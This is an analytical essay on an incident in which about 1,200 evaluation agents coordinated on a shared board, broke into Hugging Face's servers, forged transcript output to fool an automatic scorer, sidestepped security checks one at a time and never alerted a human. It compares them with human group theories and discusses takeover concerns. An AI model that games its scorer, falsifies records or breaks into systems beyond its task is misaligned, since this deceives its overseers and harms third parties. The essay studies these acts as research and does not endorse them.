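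The mistake also helps to rule out some goals. The agents on the board mostly kept looking for a way to make the scorer accept an answer. An agent that wanted to do the task as instructed would have stopped once it was sure the task was impossible, and one that wanted only to know the flag would have stopped on the first night.

We would have learned a lot if someone had told the agents that the flag was enough. Those that wanted only to pass should then have submitted it and ended their runs, while those that had come to care about the group, or about access to computers, might have carried on. The agents' submissions when their budgets ran out would also be useful evidence, but Wijk and colleagues did not study them carefully, and many runs ended before the agents could submit anything.

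### Reasons for joining the attack

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8:00 and 9:00 UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. The readers tagged each transcript with every reason for joining they found.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
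| A solution to the agent's task, or transcripts from private data | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

The readers also chose a primary motive for each agent. For about 60% it was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' transcripts.

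These figures are rough. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they think the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's transcript to see how the scorer had treated it. The AI readers were based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The readers gave each agent nearly four tags on average, so they may also have counted reasons that an agent mentioned but did not act on.

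OpenAI puts more emphasis on solutions. In its technical report, it says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and it treats this as reward hacking. This is hard to reconcile with its own finding that most of the agents already had the right flag. They may have wanted to copy a worked solution that used the intended flaw, but many were already confident that their task had no such solution. The investigators' emphasis on the scorer therefore seems better supported.

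The agents' attempts to falsify transcripts also suggest that they were targeting the automatic scorer. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying transcripts, and in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, never people. The agents apparently didn't try to disguise their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. The investigators don't know why the agents ignored that possibility.

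### The rush on 11 July

Until an agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, at about 4:40 on 11 July, about 20% of the agents active on the board had been involved in the attack or in preparing for it. Participation then rose to over 90%. (This counts only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.)

The agents look like a group that takes whatever opening appears, and their reasoning often supports that impression. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them, only a general hope of finding something interesting to share. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers knew that another agent had already searched the GLM-5 recordings and found nothing. It went ahead because even the logs of failed attempts "could have novel exploration".

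Agents had behaved in a similar way two days earlier. According to OpenAI, one of them took control of a CyberGym application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, to check whether an earlier run there had solved the agent's own task. It found nothing useful, but other agents later used the application as a base on the internet for attacking Hugging Face. The agents also seem to have dealt with security checks one at a time. In the examples that the investigators saw, agents evaded a check when it blocked their next move and did not plan much further ahead.

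However, we would also expect a sudden rush from agents with a steady aim. The agents had spent two days trying to learn about the scorer with little success, and a new source of information had just opened up. The tags suggest that many agents were opportunistic and also had an aim. Since 97 of the 100 agents showed an interest in the scorer, at least 41 of the 44 opportunists must have too.

The agents' response when the new route failed is a better test of their aims. The successor, which had taken over the founder's work, assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the machines that ran the target programs. It acknowledged that they were unlikely to find one and asked them to report negative results as well. They found no connection, and the successor then seems to have lost interest in the attack. An agent would behave this way if the attack was only a means to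 an end, but the successor's transcript stops soon afterwards, and it may have run out of budget. Wijk and colleagues think that the lack of useful results and the sudden end of many runs both contributed to the decline of the attack on 12 July.

The work on falsifying transcripts is stronger evidence of a lasting aim. The successor began to organise it on the morning of 9 July. That afternoon, an agent showed that it could insert false text into the recorded output of a command, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had altered their transcripts in some way. Early on 11 July, another agent hid the real output completely. At about 8:30, during the rush to Hugging Face, a third found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another.

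At least a dozen agents contributed to these methods and nearly a hundred reproduced them. The work had little immediate use, since it would mainly help some agent that might submit a convincing false solution days later. That makes it hard to explain as agents taking attractive opportunities as they arose. Individual agents may have been less persistent than the project, though, because instructions on the board let newcomers continue work that others had dropped.

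### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that tried them. An agent had to crash its target program to test whether an easier one would replace it, and it could not restore the original if no replacement appeared. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer, which believed it was poisoned and could not pass anyway, agreed.

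Other agents were more reluctant. KAM1196A promised to crash its target, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go on. It concluded, "We'll honor." Wijk and colleagues believe it went through with the experiment but could not confirm this.

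A third agent had a very large budget left when others asked it to end its run so that a hidden program could report on the scorer. It objected that this would forfeit its own chance. After more pressure, it decided that "our own utility maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational.

The experiments with transcripts were dangerous too. On the evening of 9 July, one agent warned the others to stop a test after all the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents' runs had ended within five minutes, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not confirm that the test caused the runs to end.

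An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to take such risks for others. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed that they were poisoned and would fail whatever they did. Even a weak preference for helping the group would be enough to make them volunteer. Agents with something to lose could be more careful. For example, the agent that invented the reporting programs deleted its more ambitious version because it thought that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases, while the risk to its own result was perhaps more than 20%.

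Everyday help between agents is stronger evidence that they were pursuing the group's interests. They usually shared their discoveries without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents leaving the general work to others to concentrate on their own tasks. Some of this help could still have served the helper. For example, one agent reasoned that assisting a peer would do nothing for its own task but might free somebody to find a method that worked for everyone. As long as the agents on the board were looking for a universal cheat, an agent could pursue its own score and the group's interests with the same actions. The reporting programs are an exception because they could help only other agents. At least one agent that left one behind described this as altruistic.

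### Refusals, limits and vetoes

The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found many statements that the attack was outside the task, and no agent that had concluded it was allowed. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, but there were exceptions:

- One agent recognised that another had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and decided not to take part.
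- Another obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It held back on ethical grounds but kept using stolen login details to explore.
- The agent that vetoed emailing the owner of a private dataset regarded the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. This was the same agent that had found the exposed Hugging Face login details and the first way into the company's servers.

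These cases show that at least some agents would not use every available means to pass. But apart from the outright refusal, the agents ruled out only particular acts within the attack, such as writing to a person or deleting a machine. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Posts on the board could also weaken an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes.

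None of the agents tried to alert a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all of the agents' transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered it. The agents' reasons for not doing so were that reporting was not their task or that there seemed to be no way to reach anybody. Some agents raised the alarm on the message board instead.

### Explanations that overlap

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It traces several of them to training. In one exercise, the internal model had to recreate software without seeing the original. It used a weakness in the test to reach the original and copied it, and training rewarded this. In another, it had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. The agent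 took control of its computer and changed the time that way, and training rewarded this too. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common over a training run.

Willison (2026) suspected on 8 August, before the full reports came out, that training was the main cause of what had gone wrong. The July runs were tests, but the agents could have kept habits from training. This would explain why they pursued a score so hard when it would do nothing for them.

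Impossible tasks explain why the agents started looking for other methods, but not why they kept going, since they could have reported that their tasks had no solution. Part of the explanation is that the internal model was trained to persist, and OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the board, so agents didn't need the internal model's particular training to join, at least once the board existed.

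Agents helped strangers who were working on different tasks, which persistence alone doesn't explain. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and share information through an official tool, and believes they extended this habit to channels they were not supposed to use. A researcher told the investigators that this training might also explain why agents followed requests from the board as if they were instructions. The investigators did not test this.

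Imitation could explain why the agents joined so quickly. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table had an assignment or a role in a division of labour as a reason for joining, so most may have copied what they saw others doing. But each newcomer had also read that others had got into Hugging Face, which was a good reason to try the same thing. It is hard to tell from their behaviour here whether the agents were copying their peers or responding to this news.

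The remaining possibility is that the group's aims went beyond the task. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and login details because these might be useful to the "swarm". One of them wrote, "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure or login details may have had the same aim, but they may also have expected these things to help them pass later.

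Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal capacity that she had expected to find agents stealing answers. She was surprised by how readily they helped peers and by projects that outlasted the runs of the agents working on them. Compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the incident feels to her more than halfway to an AI takeover, which she thinks would begin with control of the AI company. She does not claim that these agents wanted to take over, and says they made little effort to be stealthy or to plan for the long term. She worries that another jump of this size in cooperation, ambition and deception could lead agents to set up a lasting hidden presence in a company's systems.

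The agents were trying to get their task marked as passed. Their stated reasons were mainly about the scorer, they aimed their large-scale deception at it, and many of the agents that made sacrifices thought they had already failed. This evidence mostly supports one reply to Cotra, which is that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do that. But "complete their task" is too generous, because the agents knew that the instructions ruled out these methods.

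The reply answers Cotra's concern about future agents less well, because a group of agents that wants control of a server only to pass a test may be just as hard to remove as one that wants control for its own sake, at least until the test is over.

A later experiment suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on an agent's instructions. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products, which tell agents to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. Arike and colleagues' portfolio managers also nearly stopped drifting when their instructions ruled out a compromise. These results are evidence against a fixed drive to gain access by any means. They are weaker evidence of how an agent acts when it finds a thousand others already at work and asking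 for its help.

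## Do groups of AI agents behave like poorly coordinated groups of people?

The July agents duplicated each other's work, overwrote each other's files and acted on bad forecasts, much as people do in a badly run office. The comparison fits fairly well for problems of coordination. It fits less well for motivation, because the agents showed little of the slacking that weakens human groups, and for error, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A good place to start is a theory of disorderly organisations whose predictions are specific enough that agents' behaviour could contradict them.

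### The garbage can model

Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, described what they called organised anarchies, with universities as their main example. The members of such an organisation have no clear and consistent goals, don't fully understand how their own methods work, and come and go. Problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities move through it more or less independently. A choice opportunity is an occasion when people expect a decision, such as a budget meeting. Cohen, March and Olsen compared it to a garbage can because people throw in whatever problems and solutions they have with them, and the decision depends largely on what is in the can at the time.

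Suppose a university department meets to hire a lecturer. One professor complains about teaching loads, another wants to promote software she likes, and a third leaves early. The department might hire someone who reduces the teaching load, which Cohen and colleagues call resolution. It might hire someone quickly, before anybody raises the complaint (oversight). Or the complaint might move to next week's budget meeting, and the department could then hire someone without solving the problem (flight).

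The three researchers simulated this with ten participants, twenty problems and ten choices over twenty periods. In each period, every participant and problem moved to the available choice closest to a decision. Resolution was the most common way of reaching a decision only under a few conditions, such as a light workload. Participants and problems also tended to move together, so the same people kept meeting the same problems in new settings.

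Each part of the model has a rough counterpart in the July incident:

| Part of the model | Among the July agents | Where the mapping fails |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Impossible tasks, the supposed check on transcripts, crashes | Most agents shared one central problem |
| Solutions | Exposed login details, ways into servers, shared tools | Agents developed many of these on purpose |
| Participants | Agents that arrived in batches and left when their runs ended | They had no other organisation competing for their time |
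| Choice opportunities | Requests for consent or a veto | An agent could usually act without a group decision |

Agents do seem to have developed some solutions before they had a problem to solve. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents developed attack methods that were of no use for their own tasks, in one case out of intellectual interest and because a peer might need the method. On 13 July, agents resumed attacking the shared software store and gained administrator access, but the investigators are not sure that the agents ever used that access. The problem of the scorer also moved with the agents from one project to the next, as problems move with participants in the simulation.

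The model is least accurate about the agents' goals. Nearly all the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour showed an interest in the scorer, so their aim was fairly clear and widely shared, but they didn't know how the scorer worked. An agent with a clear goal can drop a solution that doesn't help, as one coordinator apparently did when it found no link between Hugging Face and the test programs.

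We could test this by running the same agents several times and changing the order in which they make their discoveries. If the garbage can model is right, the group's projects should differ between runs, depending on when each solution turned up. If the agents are steadily searching for a way past the scorer, they should end up working on much the same projects whatever the order.

Agents with a vaguer goal seem to fit the model more closely. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a thriving civilisation in Minecraft. Zombies killed many of them on the first night, and the agents abandoned many of their ambitious early tasks. They then became cautious and bureaucratic. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal on one block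 of wheat. This is a single anecdote from an informal test, but no agent could have checked whether the appointment helped the civilisation thrive. The July agents at least knew what counted as a pass.

### What groups lose as they grow

The French engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people worked alone and in groups, and published the results in 1913. People working in pairs each gave about 93% of what they could manage alone, and those in groups of eight gave about 49%, so eight people together did the work of about four.

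The loss can come from poor timing, as when people pull a rope at slightly different moments, or from reduced effort. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins separated the two by asking people to shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. In real groups of six, people produced 36% as much sound per person as they did alone. When they only believed that five others were shouting with them, they produced 74%. Reduced effort therefore accounted for 26 of the 64 percentage points lost, and interference between voices for the other 38.

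An experimenter could use the same trick on AI agents by giving two agents the same task to do alone and falsely telling one of them that five others were also working on it. If that agent tested its work less thoroughly than the other, it would be loafing, since no other agents could get in its way.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner put these losses into a general rule in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972):

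Actual productivity = potential productivity − losses from faulty process

The losses again come from poor coordination and low motivation. A group's potential performance depends on the task. When people pull a rope, their efforts add up. When everyone has to succeed, as when climbers are roped together, the weakest member sets the limit. When one right answer is enough, the group can do as well as its best member if the others recognise the answer.

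Much of the July agents' work was of this last kind, because all of them could use what one agent discovered. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way into a server and 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. A group can therefore waste most of its effort and still find something that a single agent almost certainly would not.

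This calculation depends on the agents making their attempts independently. If they fall into 12 sets of 100, and all the agents in a set try the same things, the group makes only 12 independent attempts, and its chance of success falls to about 1.2%. The agents that kept fixing the same bug in Carlini's compiler project had this problem. People who work on the same puzzle also duplicate each other's attempts, but their different training and experience give them some variety without anybody organising it.

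### One board instead of 719,400 links

Communication also gets harder as groups grow. The number of possible pairs among *n* members is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

A group of ten has 45 possible pairs of members, and a group of 1,200 has 719,400. Frederick Brooks used this count in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late software project can delay it further. Companies usually deal with the problem by having people report to managers, and Cursor eventually organised its hundreds of agents the same way.

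A shared board is another solution. Each of the 1,200 agents needs only one connection, to the board, and no agent has to know who else is there. Some insects coordinate in a similar way, through the marks their work leaves behind. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites build nests without a plan or a leader. A termite drops a pellet of soil, the growing heap prompts other termites to add theirs, and the heap becomes a pillar.

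The July agents began in much the same way. Before they wrote any messages, they could see in the shared store which files others had been fetching, and some realised this was useful. They later started their messages with "zz" because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put them at the top. Wijk and colleagues think the founder of the board may have got the idea from a folder that happened to be called "zzhacked".

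A message board removes the need for a separate link between every pair of agents, but it gives each agent too much to read. Agents sent about 63,000 messages between 7 and 13 July, not counting files. If all 1,200 agents had read every message, that would have made about 76 million readings. The agents responded by creating personal mailboxes and addressing messages to each other by name, which restored some of the pairwise contact that the board had made unnecessary.

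Old marks are also a problem. An ant's scent trail evaporates, so a trail to food that has run out soon disappears. The messages on the board stayed, so a newcomer could take a mistaken claim from the first night as current. Agents could also leave false marks, because the board didn't check names. People have similar trouble with shared documents and long email threads, but they can often ask a colleague who remembers which parts are out of date. Once a July agent's run ended, the others could consult only what it had written.

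Good ideas on the board didn't always spread, either. At least three agents seem to have falsified the recorded output of a command before the agent whose method the others adopted did. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the earlier methods didn't spread, though two of the three agents seem not to have posted them with ready-made code and instructions. The third agent's run ended about 22 seconds after it succeeded. The investigators also warn that their reconstructed times may be wrong.

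### Are smarter organisations messier?

A badly coordinated group of agents would be little cause for concern if disorder made groups harmless. Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey is relevant because it included organisations. He recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each person.

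The instructions described coherence in terms of how well a single fixed utility function explained an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself. Within each category, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. AI models also ranked far lower for coherence than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspects that they understood the question differently. At least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every person because organisations consist of people. He calls the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive. He also points out that a clever animal such as a crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand less of what it does.

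Critics object that the instructions combined two different properties, having many complicated goals and working against oneself. A large company has far more goals than it did with ten employees, so a single utility function describes it less well, but its departments may still cooperate. The raters may therefore have found only that intelligent things have complicated goals, which would not be surprising.

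Sohl-Dickstein also raises the more important objection, that a less coherent entity can be more effective if it is more capable. He suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. Suppose a small firm has a capability of 100 and applies 50% of it coherently, while a large one has 1,000 and applies 20%. The large firm wastes a greater share of its capability but is four times as effective (200 compared with 50). The US Congress ranked among the least coherent organisations in the survey, yet it has considerable power.

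Groups of agents, like groups of people, seem able to achieve a lot even when they waste effort. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* notes that in September OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Those agents may have wasted a great deal of effort. The July agents certainly wasted some, and they still broke into another company.

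Sohl-Dickstein proposes measuring organisations more objectively, by the share of their staff, money or time that goes to things unrelated to their mission. For agents, one could count the tokens they use on such things. But someone would first have to decide what the July agents' mission was. The time they spent on fooling the scorer would count as unrelated if their mission was to solve the assigned tasks, but not if it was to pass.

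### Mob, groupthink or tribe?

Commentators have compared the July agents with several kinds of human group. These comparisons lead to different predictions about how agents join, how they handle doubts, and what remains when members leave.

Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* compares the agents to people swept up in a mob, who excuse what they do because everyone around them is doing it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that a small difference between two such crowds can greatly change how many people join in. In his example, 100 people are in a square. One will riot on their own, one will join once one other person is rioting, one will join once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If we replace the person who needs one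 other rioter with someone who needs two, only the first person riots.

Copies of one model probably have similar thresholds, so we might expect nearly all of them to join at once or hardly any to join. The rush to join the attack fits this, but it followed the discovery of a way into Hugging Face's servers, which gave every agent a new reason to join at the same time. The attack also continued on a smaller scale on 13 July, after most of the crowd had left. Mob behaviour explains why some agents joined, such as the one that gave "peers doing it" as a reason, but not how the attack began or why some agents carried on.

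Groupthink is a more specific idea. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of close-knit groups can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives properly. They keep their doubts to themselves and put pressure on anyone who disagrees. If this happened in July, we would expect agents to have made better judgements alone than on the board.

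The false belief about the scorer is the obvious candidate for groupthink, but the agents were near copies reading the same paper, so each might have reached it alone. They also dropped other ideas when they had evidence against them. An early theory on the board was that the agents' computers crashed because they were short of memory, but it lost support after many agents reported crashes without heavy memory use. The belief about the scorer was much harder to test. Giving the paper to isolated agents would help settle the question. If nearly all of them also decided not to submit the flag, we would not need groupthink to explain the mistake.

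The July agents vetoed each other's proposals, complained about broken holds and argued over who should sacrifice a run. A single mind should not have to bargain with itself, so this behaviour is some evidence against thinking of a swarm of agents as one. The AI safety researcher David Krueger, quoted in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, suggests that this may be the better way to think of a swarm, which he compares to a beehive.

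Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents formed a tribe, not a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours. A tribe has shared knowledge, which Morris thinks humans built up in three steps. People first imitated their peers, which produced norms. They then imitated people with prestige, which produced shared ideals and a willingness to sacrifice. Finally, they came to value tradition, which produced lasting institutions. He sees the same steps in the agents' holds and vetoes, their risky experiments and their signatures.

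Only this account predicts that customs should outlast the members who started them. Some evidence supports this. After 13 July, another group of agents rediscovered the board, adopted the first group's method of signing messages, and used it much more than the first group had. Wijk and colleagues mention this only briefly because it fell outside the period they were investigating.

Other parts of Morris's account are weaker. He says that the agents rewrote their records to present themselves favourably, as human communities do, but the investigators found that the agents wanted to deceive an automatic scorer. Many of the agents that made sacrifices believed they had already failed. Morris says that the behaviour emerged spontaneously, but OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate with other agents. The board did have one weakness that Morris thinks swarms have, which is that a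 few compromised members can mislead the rest. For most of the time the board existed, anybody could post an order under any name.

Mynavi News' *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the customs. It argues that the agents first used the store as an external memory, then developed rules to prevent congestion, duplicated work and impersonation. The timing fits, because mailboxes appeared when the list of messages became too long, and signatures appeared soon after one agent accidentally posted as another. I find this more convincing than the tribe explanation for how the customs began, though later agents may still have followed some of them simply because they were customs. One could test this by giving agents a board that verifies every sender and already contains signed messages. Agents should keep signing there only if they value the tradition, since signatures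 would no longer be needed to prevent impersonation.

Mynavi News also suggests that successes may have spread faster than caution. Hundreds of agents could use what they read in a post about a working attack, but a post about doubts offered them nothing to use and had no authority to stop them. Human organisations have the same problem, which is one reason some give a safety officer the power to halt work. No agent on the board had that power, since a veto worked only if the others chose to obey it.

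### How agents differ from people

Groups of agents differ most clearly from groups of people in their motivation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate free-riding, where a member benefits from common work but leaves it to others. A few agents stayed with their own tasks, and agents generally preferred work that would also help them. But newcomers often joined whatever project was under way without asking whether they would benefit. One agent reasoned that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to others with their own deadlines. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who was not involved in the investigation, told Gizmodo that this altruism surprised him and that he would not have expected it a year earlier.

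In at least one partial exception, an agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had finished using it, because a rush of other agents might lead someone to close the gap. The investigators' AI readers tended to be charitable, so they may also have missed some free-riding. Still, the agents behaved very differently from Latané's shouters. This may be a result of training, since agents that learned by succeeding together had little reason to learn to loaf. If so, agents trained to compete might behave quite differently in a group.

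An agent's run also ends when its budget runs out. An employee who ruins a project usually has to face colleagues afterwards, and one who helps can expect some help in return. A July agent near the end of its budget could expect neither, so it lacked one normal reason to be careful and one normal reason to be selfish. This helped coordinators find volunteers for dangerous experiments. If a company gave all its agents long budgets, they might be less willing to volunteer.

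Agents exchange messages very quickly. On 9 July, according to the times written in their messages, an agent asked at 17:04 whether a new way of falsifying output could fool the scorer, and had a detailed answer by 17:10. A committee of people could hardly have met in that time. Speed helps a group correct mistakes as well as spread them, but it leaves little time for outsiders to step in. It also made some human customs work badly, such as the veto period, which one agent set at about 40 seconds.

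The difference that matters most for a group's judgement is that copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their errors. Averaging the guesses of many people works well because their errors partly cancel. If each agent's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average, as a share of one agent's, is

*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates of 1,200 agents is hardly more accurate than averaging those of two independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for the July agents, nearly all of which ran on one model. Sharing a model helped them understand each other's very short messages, so copies can communicate easily, but they have trouble noticing what they have all missed.

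Using several models should reduce the shared errors. The Minecraft researchers also ran a game between ten agents based on GPT-6.1 Sol and ten based on Claude Opus 5.5, in which a software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared ways around it, while several of the Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In a mixed team, the GPT agents might have corrected them. But mixing models can also have drawbacks, as Kim and colleagues found with mixed teams on web research.

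## What can observed behaviour establish, and what can it not?

The agents' actions in the attack on Hugging Face fit two different motives, because an agent looking for solutions to the test and an agent looking for the scorer's code would copy much the same private data. When the attack became public, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that the goal was to steal the solutions. It also cited Hugging Face's own analysis, which found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. In August, after going through the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

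### One record, several goals

MacDermott and colleagues sent a program across a windy grid, where it always headed for the nearest goal squares. When reaching any of four squares met the goal, the program scored 18.9 for its real goal and about 35.4 for the goal that best fitted its moves. An observer who picked the goal with the higher score would have picked the wrong one.

A goal can also include conditions that never come up. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a tennis player who wants to win and one who wants to win by a certain margin. The two might play the same match, point for point.

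Goals are harder to infer from behaviour when the task is impossible. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze without any cheese, where no route is better than any other, so an observer can't tell a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. Many of the July agents were in a similar position, since nothing they did could bring them closer to a solution of the intended kind. Their behaviour therefore shows what they did when they couldn't solve the task properly, but it is weak evidence of how much they wanted to.

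Arghal and colleagues write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, and they want researchers to examine a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Few people outside an AI company can examine the internal activity of its newest models, but anyone who can run an agent can change its situation and see how its behaviour changes.

### Changing the situation

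Suppose an agent is working alone on an impossible hacking task in a simulated network. After some hours it finds a password, enters a server that might hold the scorer's code, and searches it. It may want a passing score, or it may want access to computers for its own sake. Or it may be searching loosely, and the password was simply the latest thing that looked promising. These explanations agree about what has happened so far, but they predict different things once an experimenter changes the test:

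| Change | If it wants a pass | If it wants access | If it searches loosely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give full marks for a correct report that the task is impossible | Files the report and stays out of the server | Enters the server anyway | Does either, depending on what it notices first |
| Remove the obstacle by making the task solvable | Solves the task | Enters the server anyway | Solves it if a solution turns up before the password |
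| Offer a cheaper route, such as an acceptable answer in an open file | Submits the answer | Enters the server before submitting | Submits the answer if it finds the file first |
| Repeat the run unchanged | Tries various routes to a pass | Tries various routes into servers | Ends up in unrelated places |
| Set a new job that a person will mark | Works on getting the person's approval | Looks for passwords | Does nothing that one could predict from the first job |

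In the test that changes the reward, the experimenters first run the original task 20 times, and the agent enters the server in 16 of those runs. They then tell the agent that correctly reporting that the task is impossible earns full marks. In 20 new runs, the agent enters the server in 3.

The drop from 16 to 3 suggests that the reward matters. How much it favours one explanation depends on how often each of them predicts that the agent will stay out. Say this is 90% of runs for an agent that wants a pass, 20% for one that wants access and 60% for a loose searcher. (All these figures are invented.) Compared with loose search, the new runs favour the wish to pass by

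(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁷ × (0.1 / 0.4)³ ≈ 15 to 1

The same calculation for an agent that wants access gives about 250 million to 1. The experiment therefore nearly rules out one rival explanation but not the other, and testing another row of the table would be more useful than repeating this one.

The enormous second figure is only as reliable as the 20% used to calculate it. An agent that wanted access would also stay out if it suspected a trap or was willing to wait for a better moment. For such an agent, the right figure might be 90%, and then we would learn nothing from the experiment.

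The agent also has to believe the announcement. In July, agents trusted a published paper about how the scorer worked and were apparently wrong. Experimenters could check whether the agent believes the announcement by repeating it in a network that contains no password. If the agent still doesn't report that the task is impossible, it either disbelieves the announcement or hasn't realised that there is no solution, and the main result is much weaker evidence.

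### Who is in the sample

Nobody designed the July incident as an experiment, so the investigators had to work with the runs that had happened, and they saw only some of those. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. It first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later added 1,196, some of which were also in the first set, found by searching for the address of the main message board. Nearly all of the evidence therefore comes from agents that had found the board.

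About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board (58%) took part in the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the attackers were 3.5% of the total, and if it launched 50,000, they were 1.4%. None of these percentages measures how inclined the model is to attack. Many of the other agents may never have faced the same choice, because they had solvable tasks, small budgets or no idea that the board existed. Some may also have cheated in ways that a search for the board's address would not find.

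The figure of over 90% joining covers an even narrower group, because it excludes agents that had only recently found the board. It might also exclude agents that looked at the board, decided against joining and went back to their own tasks.

The tags for motives have a similar weakness, because nobody tagged a comparison group of agents that stayed out of the attack. Nearly all of the 100 tagged agents showed an interest in the scorer, but the board was full of projects about the scorer, so agents that stayed out may have been just as interested. If so, that interest would help explain what agents on the board were doing in general, but not why some attacked Hugging Face and others didn't.

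### What 700 copies are worth

It is tempting to treat 700 attackers as 700 separate pieces of evidence. If any two agents' decisions have a correlation of *r*, then *n* agents carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula follows from the one for averaging correlated guesses. For *n* = 700 it gives:

| Correlation between agents | Equivalent number of independent agents |
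|---|---|
| 0 | 700 |
| 0.01 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between agents, even 7,000 agents would provide only as much information as 10 independent ones. If 90% of a group joined an attack, the usual margin of error would be about 2 percentage points with 700 independent agents, but about 19 with 10. That is too wide to tell whether nearly all of the group joined or only about three quarters.

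The right value of *r* depends on the question. A researcher studying what one model does in one exact situation can treat its isolated runs as independent, like throws of the same loaded die. The July runs weren't isolated, because one agent's discovery reached hundreds of others. If that agent had crashed the night before, far fewer might have joined the attack.

Even isolated copies of a model are poor evidence about AI agents in general, because they share the same training. About 95% of the July agents ran on one model, so the incident is closer to one observation about AI agents in general than to 700. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that behaved similarly add a little more evidence.

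### Chains of thought as evidence of motive

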